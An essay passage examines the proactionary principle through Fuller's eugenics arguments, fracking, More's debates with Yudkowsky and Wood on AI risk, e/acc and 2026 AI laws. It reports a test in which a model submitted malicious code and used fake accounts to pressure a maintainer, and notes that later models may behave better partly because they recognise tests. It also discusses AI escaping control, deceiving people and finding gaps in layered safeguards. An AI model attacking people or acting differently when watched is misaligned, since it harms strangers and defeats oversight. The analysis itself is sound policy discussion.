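David and Meredith find it paradoxical to make genes intellectual property so that the public can hold them in common and companies can't enclose them. Fuller reasonably answers that the idea of a genetic commons is a "Trojan horse", because firms that are already powerful would benefit most from anything left free for all to use. A state that owned the rights could charge those firms or refuse them a license. But it could also license a person's genes over their objection. Shared traits make this problem worse, because one member of a group can't withhold a gene that the others have agreed to license.

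The blog Utopia or Dystopia's *God’s a Hedge fund Manager, and I’m a Lab Rat* objects that thousands of genes influence a trait such as intelligence, so there may be no single valuable gene to own or improve. It also objects that Fuller and Lipinska say little about protecting children, a strange gap in a defence of eugenics. A child whose parents chose an experimental genome had no say in it, unlike an adult who volunteers for a risky gene therapy. David and Meredith grant that there may be room for a liberating eugenics once its murderous forms are rejected, but they note that people still dispute where the line falls.

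### Who takes the risks and who pays

Fuller agrees with More about the burden of proof. He told the Breakthrough Institute that the proactionary principle should govern innovation overall, with precaution as a "side constraint" that its supporters must justify case by case. He thinks European law wrongly puts precaution first. In a passage of the book quoted by Scalambrino, Fuller and Lipinska complain that the European approach makes people worry about who will be harmed before they consider who will benefit, regardless of how many people are in each group.

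Fuller also holds that laboratory experiments, simulations and clinical trials can't replace what people learn from using a technology in the real world. Max More made a similar point about learning by acting. But learning this way makes the public experimental subjects, so it matters a great deal whether they have agreed to take part.

Fuller discusses consent in an essay for the Lifeboat Foundation. He starts with the social theorist Richard Titmuss's argument that citizens have a duty to serve as research subjects because they have already benefited from experiments on others. Fuller sees two obstacles to reviving that duty. The Nazis used it to punish people they considered undesirable, and today a drug company would probably keep the gains. He therefore suggests a right to take part in science, an idea he credits to the bioethicist Sarah Chan, under which people would organise and bring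 their own concerns to researchers.

More could happily accept such a right but not so easily a duty, and Fuller hasn't clearly given up the idea of a duty. He told the Breakthrough Institute that the book allows for a "right" or "duty" to be active in science, and his complaint about drug companies would no longer apply if the state owned the results. His comments about Facebook are not reassuring either. The company had manipulated the news feeds of 700,000 users to study their emotions. Fuller thought the problem was mainly rhetorical, and guessed that most users would have welcomed the research if Facebook had told them about it and shared the findings. Facebook could have tested that guess by asking them first.

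Fuller gave consent more weight in a scheme he described in a 2013 article for the *Guardian*. Vetted volunteers would sign private contracts to take part in experiments too risky for ordinary review boards, on ships just outside territorial waters. Fuller would require the researchers to publish every result, good or bad. This is close to More's position and has the same weakness, because the contracts would not cover people on shore.

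When experiments go wrong, Fuller relies on compensation. In his 2014 essay, he calls for risk-taking on the scale of our ancestors' "often outright violent experiments", but with better monitoring and "adequate compensation, if not restitution, for those violated in the process". Requiring full compensation would discourage experiments that do more harm than good. If an experiment brought $10 million of benefits and did $15 million of harm, paying its victims in full would use up more than the benefits, so nobody would have a financial reason to run it. But Fuller doesn't settle how much victims would get or who would pay them, whereas More put the duty of restitution on the producer or user responsible. Money also can't compensate people who are killed. Fuller answers that the value of a life is not just in living it, and that society should honour the legacy of those who took risks. That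 may console a volunteer, but it offers very little to someone whom others put at risk.

Fuller differs from More most over the role of the state. He wants a "proactionary welfare state" that would spread the entrepreneur's attitude to everyone, where today only people with money can afford it. He told Savirimuthu that governments suit this role better than drug companies do, because taxes keep coming in even when a project fails. Holbrook and Briggle, summarising his earlier work, describe a state that rewards risk-takers and protects citizens from the bad consequences of their risks. In the harsher 2014 essay, Fuller writes that proactionaries would leave people to face even the worst results of what they do, while recognising them for having done what they could. The two accounts are compatible if the state compensates bystanders and lets the risk-takers bear their own losses, though Fuller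 doesn't put it that way.

Fuller told the Breakthrough Institute that he also has no principled objection to coercive power, as long as those who use it state a positive goal and accept being judged by it. One of his precedents is the American policy of busing children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to mix classes and races, which he treats as a social experiment. The best defence of More's burden of proof was that people who use the force of law against others owe them a justification. Under Fuller's version, if the state wants to run an experiment, the burden falls on the citizens who would rather not take part, so the rule could fail to protect them.

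That is why the question of who bears the harm is so damaging. Carl Elliott, a professor of bioethics whose review Scalambrino quotes, wrote that Fuller and Lipinska show little sign of knowing how their plans might sound to disabled people or ethnic minorities. He brought up the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated, and asked "who exactly is expected to take those risks". Scalambrino defends the book as a search for the best kind of eugenics, given that some kind is coming anyway, but even if it is, that doesn't answer Elliott's question.

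Fuller nearly concedes the point. He told Savirimuthu that humanity's motto is "Whatever does not kill me makes me stronger", but admitted that the two uses of "me" may refer to different groups of people. He proposes that individuals identify with a project that will outlast them. Some people do, and they make good volunteers, but officials can't assume that everyone else does, least of all groups that past researchers have mistreated.

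The closing manifesto is meant to make the arrangement democratic. Fuller says the final chapter is about making the public "scientifically enfranchised", so that taking part in research becomes a normal part of life. David and Meredith object that people would steer science by investing their money and their biology, with very unequal information about what they were agreeing to. Fuller's proposal to publish results in plain language would help somewhat, but volunteers most need to know results that don't exist yet.

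### Fracking and the use of principles

Holbrook and Briggle doubt that the two principles are really opposed. Their example is fracking, which means pumping fluid underground at high pressure to release oil and gas. In 1947 engineers from the Stanolind company pumped 1,000 gallons of thickened gasoline into a Kansas gas well, with unimpressive results. Two years later, treating 332 wells raised average production by 75 per cent. By 2010 drillers had used the technique about 2.5 million times worldwide. The early engineers knew enough about the wells' output to think that more trials might be worthwhile, but their knowledge didn't cover what the chemicals might do to groundwater or where all the water would come from.

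Holbrook and Briggle describe a scale of how much people should know about such effects before going ahead, from nothing to everything. They argue that only caricatures of the precautionary and proactionary principles sit at the ends. More allows restrictions on probable and severe harms, and the European Commission applies precaution together with proportionality and cost-benefit analysis. In the broad middle of the scale, the two principles could lead to much the same policy.

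They also argue that people can use either principle to disguise decisions they have already made. For an environmentalist the worst outcome of fracking is pollution, while for an investor it is a poor return, so both can call themselves precautionary and want opposite things. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is precautionary about fracking and proactionary about wind and solar power. Holbrook and Briggle would therefore use principles only to start a discussion. They would replace the burden of proof with a "burden of risk", which means deciding in each case who should reduce the uncertainty, who should bear which harms and who should repair the damage.

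Lipinska and Fuller replied by email in March 2013, and the four published their correspondence as *Exchange on Holbrook and Briggle's "Knowing and Acting"* (Briggle, Fuller and colleagues, 2013). Lipinska objected that her opponents had reduced the precautionary principle to a tool for inquiry. She argued that both sides want scientists to assess risks, but somebody then has to decide which risks are acceptable, and the principle contains a moral judgement about that. Holbrook answered that this was what worried him, because it meant the decision was made before anyone had looked at the case. Lipinska then denied wanting principles to work like "cookie-cutters" and called them aids to interpretation, which is close to what Holbrook and Briggle had proposed.

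Fuller replied that the distinction comes down to the question "What is a human being for?", and that humans are either animals with oversized brains or "deities in need of more resources". Briggle was willing to sort people into precautionaries and proactionaries by their outlook, but he denied that an outlook translates directly into policy. Fuller agreed that the principles have to limit one another in practice, but insisted that it still matters which comes first. For example, a judge who puts precaution first presumes that fracking is bad until the drillers show that the damage will be minimal, while a judge who puts the proactionary principle first presumes it is good until opponents show that damage is probable.

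Fuller is right on that narrower point. Suppose a precautionary regulator would stop drilling if the chance of serious contamination were above 5 per cent, and a proactionary one only if it were above 40 per cent. Both would allow it at 2 per cent and forbid it at 60, but at 20 per cent only the proactionary one would allow it. The difference is one of degree, as Holbrook and Briggle say, but it still changes decisions, especially about new technologies for which nobody has good figures. *Knowledge kills action*, the later version of their paper, gives the example of fracking. New York imposed a moratorium while it studied the effects, whereas Texas and Pennsylvania let drilling proceed and dealt with problems along the way.

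Two regulators could set different thresholds without any theory of what humans are for, simply because one answers to farmers who drink from wells and the other to landowners who collect royalties. A worldview makes more difference when it changes what counts as a loss. Fuller told the Breakthrough Institute that the extinction of a species is compatible with what he values in biodiversity, as long as people have kept its genetic material, recorded how it lived and can bring it back. Someone who values wild animals for their own sake would disagree, and better data on the risks wouldn't settle the disagreement.

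Even so, the worldview doesn't settle what to do about a particular gas well. A proactionary could oppose fracking on the grounds that cheap gas delays better sources of energy. Fuller argued similarly against the US government's rescue of American carmakers, which he thought had removed a good incentive to develop electric cars.

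## The proactionary principle in arguments about AI

In the spring of 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to wait six months before developing anything more powerful than the newest version of ChatGPT. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought this far too little and wanted to "shut it all down". Max More disagreed with both in an essay, *Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress*. According to Lincoln Cannon's *AI Apocalypse* (2023), he called the pause "a terrible idea" that China and Russia would probably ignore. He also warned of a "hardware overhang", in which computing power would build up during a pause and make progress more abrupt afterwards, and objected that a pause would delay medicine and life extension.

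That last harm could be very large. Suppose ageing kills 100,000 people a day, AI will eventually cure it, and a six-month pause delays the cure by six months. The pause would then cause about 18 million deaths. But about 8 billion people are alive, so the pause would still prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the probability of extinction by more than about 0.23 percentage points. If AI has only a one-in-ten chance of curing ageing, the break-even point is 0.023 percentage points. Deaths from ageing therefore aren't enough to decide whether a pause is justified. More's better argument is that a pause might not reduce the risk, and could raise it if the overhang is real.

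More still wanted safeguards on AI. Cannon reports that he opposed connecting powerful AI to dangerous systems, preferred special-purpose AI to general AI, and favoured reasonable transparency. In another essay that year, *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*, More proposed holding the makers and users of AI accountable through existing liability law, product recalls and insurance. He particularly wanted to avoid a central "Department of AI". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and by "existential opportunity" More meant the comparable gains that people might miss.

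Liability has an advantage when experts disagree this much. A regulator has to estimate how dangerous a model is before allowing it, whereas a court can wait and establish what the model did. LawAI, a legal research group, similarly argues that liability can work despite disagreement about the risks. The prospect of paying damages can also influence companies early, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes it as a financial incentive to test for risks before release.

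Existing law may not provide much of that incentive. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, the only route clearly open to victims is negligence, which requires them to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. Courts tend to judge care narrowly, so after a road accident they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether anyone needed to drive such a large car. A court might likewise ask whether a company skipped a standard test, but not whether it should have built the model. Strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm however careful it was, would fill this gap, but legislators or judges would have to extend it to AI.

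### Wood's criticisms and the arithmetic of disaster

In *The rise of AI*, the futurist David Wood (2023) shared More's hopes for the technology but thought More had offered only a choice between stopping AI and hurrying to get its benefits, leaving out the option of developing it responsibly. More rightly replied in a comment that his measures would slow AI compared with doing nothing, and that someone who thought in such binary terms would have exempted AI companies from liability.

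Wood also objected to More's picture of regulation as a ban on everything until someone proves it safe. He argued, much as Taleb and colleagues had, that regulators could be strict only about errors that might be ruinous. More replied that agencies don't work like that, because of officials' incentives and because industries tend to capture their regulators. He gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a classic example of harmful regulation. More's reply is a good reason to design an agency carefully, but it doesn't refute the point about ruin, because an agency that blocked many useful products could still be worth having if it stopped one irreversible disaster.

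More and Wood also disagreed about how to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. More quoted a list of eight conditions that must all hold for one to occur: the AI must have real intelligence, pursue its own goals, be able to act in the world, escape control, have no rivals, have an alien morality, improve itself and deceive people. He multiplied the probabilities of these conditions and got a very small number. Wood objected that AI could also cause a catastrophe through hacking, design flaws, unforeseen surroundings or interactions with other AIs. He argued that the probabilities of these causes should be added, since any one of them might be enough.

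Invented figures show how much depends on the method.

| Assumption | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Eight independent conditions at 50% each, all required | 0.4% |
| The first condition at 50%, and each later one at 90% once the earlier ones hold | 24% |
| Four independent routes at 5% each, any one sufficient | 18.5% |
| Four routes at 5% each that always occur together | 5% |
| Four independent failures at 5% each, at least two required | 1.4% |

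The 0.4 per cent is 0.5⁸, and the 18.5 per cent is 1 − 0.95⁴. The first calculation leaves out every route to disaster that doesn't need all eight conditions. It also treats the conditions as independent, although an AI much more intelligent than people would probably be better at deceiving them too. The second calculation assumes that each route is enough to cause disaster by itself. That is doubtful, because Wood writes that catastrophe would come from a combination of adverse developments in two or more factors. If he meant that at least two of the four must go wrong, the answer is 1.4 per cent.

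More took his list from Rohit Krishnan's *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, which has a ninth condition, that the AI develops fast. Krishnan modelled his equation on the one the astronomer Frank Drake devised in 1961 to estimate the number of alien civilisations. He treated the conditions as independent but wasn't very worried about links between them, because he expected people to allow for these when they chose their numbers. He also restricted the equation to "smart enough AI". He excluded an AI so far beyond people that it could do almost anything, since the conditions would then all be met or all fail together. The AI Yudkowsky fears is close to the kind Krishnan excluded, so a small result from the equation is poor evidence against Yudkowsky's view.

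More told Wood that he had been uneasy about multiplying and had listed obstacles to disaster instead. He conceded that adding makes sense for the full range of AI risks, and that his essay could mislead readers about which risks his list covered. He still thought a list of obstacles mostly suited the scenario in which AI kills everyone. Even in that scenario, someone has to judge whether one advance could remove several obstacles at once.

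### Slow change and the debate of January 2026

Two years later More turned to the singularity, the idea that superintelligent AI will bring sudden and overwhelming change. In *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* (June 2025), he argued that businesses, regulators and a distrustful public would slow the transition, as happened with electrification and personal computers. He expected a surge of progress rather than an explosion. In *The Non-Singular Singularity* (August 2025), he asked whether people could keep change accelerating while avoiding an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself more intelligent.

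If he is right about the delays in putting AI to use, people have more time to notice harm and correct it, and his presumption in favour of innovation depends most on their being able to do so. But the same delays mean that a pause would hold back the benefits less. If clinical trials and slow hospitals are delaying a cure for ageing, pausing work on larger models for six months might delay it by only a few weeks. The delays are shortest inside AI laboratories, where researchers can start using a better model the day they finish it.

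More debated Yudkowsky on 9 January 2026 in an online event with Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the future of technology. All four had argued about the same questions on the Extropians' mailing list decades earlier. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer considers himself a transhumanist, reports that More again raised the deaths from ageing, while Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence built with today's opaque methods would kill everyone.

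According to *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary from Stellar Moments, Max More asked why many AIs with different training and different pressures on them would all turn against people. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly, is as dangerous as an AI with one. Bill Gates wants many things, he said, but he won't give you a billion dollars. This shows that having varied goals doesn't make an AI friendly, but not that none of its goals would be friendly, which is the point More was disputing.

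More also argued that large language models were reaching their limits and had done nothing truly novel. The claim about novelty was out of date within the year. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, found a completely new construction in the proof.

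Sandberg took a middle position, the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which several imperfect safeguards cover one another's holes. If each of four independent safeguards misses one dangerous action in ten, all four miss the same action only once in 10,000. But an intelligent AI would look for the actions that all four miss. Sandberg admitted that the safeguards would eventually fail and thought the practical question was whether people could build enough of them.

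More's strongest point was about enforcement. He thought that only a global authoritarian regime could stop AI, and that such a regime would threaten humanity's future. Yudkowsky's proposal did little to ease that fear, since he imagined the US and China agreeing to a ban and then bombing the data centres of a country that broke it. Sandberg replied that treaties can be surprisingly effective, but he also expected AI to become harder to monitor as it needs less equipment. That difficulty would support More's doubts about any ban, but also Yudkowsky's case for imposing one soon.

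Yudkowsky said that he and More differed in their predictions, not their values. If so, whether development should go ahead depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. More found Yudkowsky's scenarios compelling as stories but not as proof, and under his principle, that lack of proof is enough to let development go ahead. If developers had to prove that superintelligence would be safe, More's doubts wouldn't be enough, because he hasn't proved that.

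### Fuller's complaint about Bostrom

Fuller objects to the whole way the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks about existential risk. Bostrom worries that a superintelligence could destroy humanity while pursuing a trivial goal, such as collecting paper clips. In *Why Superintelligence May Not Help Us Think about Existential Risks*, published by the Lifeboat Foundation, Fuller calls this outlook un-transhumanist. The copy on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies website includes his complaint that it is "precautionary rather than proactionary".

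Fuller's model is Herman Kahn, an American strategist who planned for life after nuclear war. In a second essay for the IEET, Fuller argues that societies should imagine that the catastrophe has already happened and develop the technologies survivors would need. He says that the US government supported a communications network that could survive an attack, and that the world got the internet even though the attack never came.

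That is a good argument for preparing, but people can prepare for a disaster while also trying to prevent it. The Cold War powers also tried hard to avoid a nuclear war, so its absence doesn't show that planning for the aftermath was enough. Kahn's plans also work only if some people survive. Fuller answers that people can't annihilate all of humanity and can recover from their mistakes, but he assumes this, and Bostrom doubts it. Fuller also compares existential risk to Pascal's wager, in which an enormous stake makes up for a tiny probability. The comparison doesn't fit Yudkowsky's view, because he thinks disaster is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods.

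### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement begun in 2022 that favours developing technology, above all AI, as fast as possible. Its founder used the name Beff Jezos until *Forbes* identified him as Guillaume Verdon. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* contrasts the movement with AI safety researchers, whom it describes as following the precautionary principle. E/acc thus opposes precaution roughly as the proactionary principle used to. It also resembles More's extropian movement, and in *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), a long-standing extropian wrote that e/acc gave him "similar vibes".

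There is little evidence that More influenced e/acc. The movement's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* credit the physicist Jeremy England and the accelerationist philosopher Nick Land, but don't mention More, extropy or the proactionary principle. Verdon's company, Extropic AI, shares a word with More's movement, but that doesn't show that he took his arguments from More. The *Notes* also distinguish e/acc from transhumanism, on the grounds that e/acc has no particular loyalty to biological life.

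The *Notes* also justify speed very differently from More. On their account, the laws of thermodynamics favour arrangements of matter that capture more energy, life and intelligence do this well, and capitalism does it on a larger scale. People should therefore help the process along, following the "will of the universe". But a process can tend to happen without being good, so the conclusion doesn't follow. A reader commenting on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because nature wants to recycle her nutrients. More would want the doctor to treat her. He had criticised precaution for putting nature before people, and e/acc can be criticised for the same reason.

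The practical arguments in the *Notes* are closer to More's. The *Notes* maintain that societies are too complex for anyone to control from above, so people should stay free to experiment and find out through the market what a technology is good for. More makes a similar claim about experts in his case for an open society. But the *Notes* include no procedures like More's for assessing a technology and reviewing the decision. More's principle would allow a restriction if an honest assessment showed that a model's expected harms exceeded its benefits, but someone whose aim is to accelerate would have no obvious reason to ask for that assessment.

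The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is a supporter of e/acc. The Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023) noted that he had added the "e/acc" tag to his online profile. In an essay that year for his firm, a16z, he argued that AI regulation was a case of Baptists and bootleggers, in which sincere campaigners for a ban give cover to people who profit from it. More gives a similar warning about regulatory capture, but the similarity shows only that both men are suspicious of regulators.

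Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) goes further. He lists the precautionary principle among his enemies and calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had nobody slowed it down, "a form of murder". Like More, he counts the harm done by delay, but he leaves out the uncertainty. More would ask how likely the AI was to prevent those deaths and what else it might have done. Andreessen shows more concern for human welfare than the *Notes* do, calling the "techno-capital machine" pro-human. But he also writes that more technology can solve any problem, including those technology caused, which assumes that its harms are always reversible.

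### The laws and evidence of 2026

Applying More's ten components to the AI laws of 2026 takes some interpretation, and the verdicts here are not his. Details of the laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Details of the bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress come from The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

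| Law or bill | Status | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks; whistleblower protections; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | For developers with annual revenue above $500 million: published frameworks; reports of critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
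| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Independent audits every year from 2028 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Circulating in Congress by October 2026 | No licences for evaluators; government can block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk; overrides some state laws |

The state requirements fit More's principle well. They largely preserve the freedom to innovate, because developers still decide whether to release their models. Incident reports help people learn from models in use, and independent auditors are the disinterested experts he asked for. He could reasonably object to the overlap, since a company might have to report one incident under two deadlines. New York's $1 million fine is also small, at 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

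Anthropic's draft comes closest to More's burden of proof. More had compared precaution to an injunction issued without a court, and under the draft the government would have to go to court. The draft's test is stricter than More's because it requires a harm to be imminent, while he asks whether it is probable and severe. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of helping someone start a pandemic within three years, More's instruction to put irreversible harms first would favour acting now, but a court would probably not call the danger imminent.

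The government would also need evidence, and the company holds most of it. State disclosure laws could make the company release some of it, so a federal law that overrode them would make the court test even harder to meet. It is uncertain how far the draft would override state laws, because Anthropic called that part of the wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

More ranks proven threats above hypothetical ones, so it matters what counts as proven. Benefits can be hypothetical too, but AI's ability to help radiologists detect breast cancer no longer is. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), radiologists using AI found 80.5 per cent of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without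 it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Banning that tool would now mean losing a measurable benefit. The trial is much weaker evidence of what would be lost by pausing the most powerful general models, because reading mammograms is the kind of special-purpose work that More preferred in 2023. Researchers also established the benefit by testing the tool carefully, which counts against treating assessment as mere delay. Ageing kills people, but nobody has shown that AI will stop it, and anyone who discounts speculative disasters should discount speculative cures as well.

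On the other side, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and it says no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

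This proves that a model can deceive and attack strangers under those conditions, but not that AI will escape control or kill anyone. On Krishnan's list, the conditions about pursuing goals, acting in the world and deceiving people no longer seem to have only a 50 per cent chance of being met. If those three are certain and the other five stay at 50 per cent, the product rises from 0.4 to 3.1 per cent.

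The incident also shows a gap in More's reliance on liability. An attack that does no damage gives the victim little to sue for, so it might never reach court. A law requiring reports of near misses would reveal it. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less, which looks like the correction More expects. But those models also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test.
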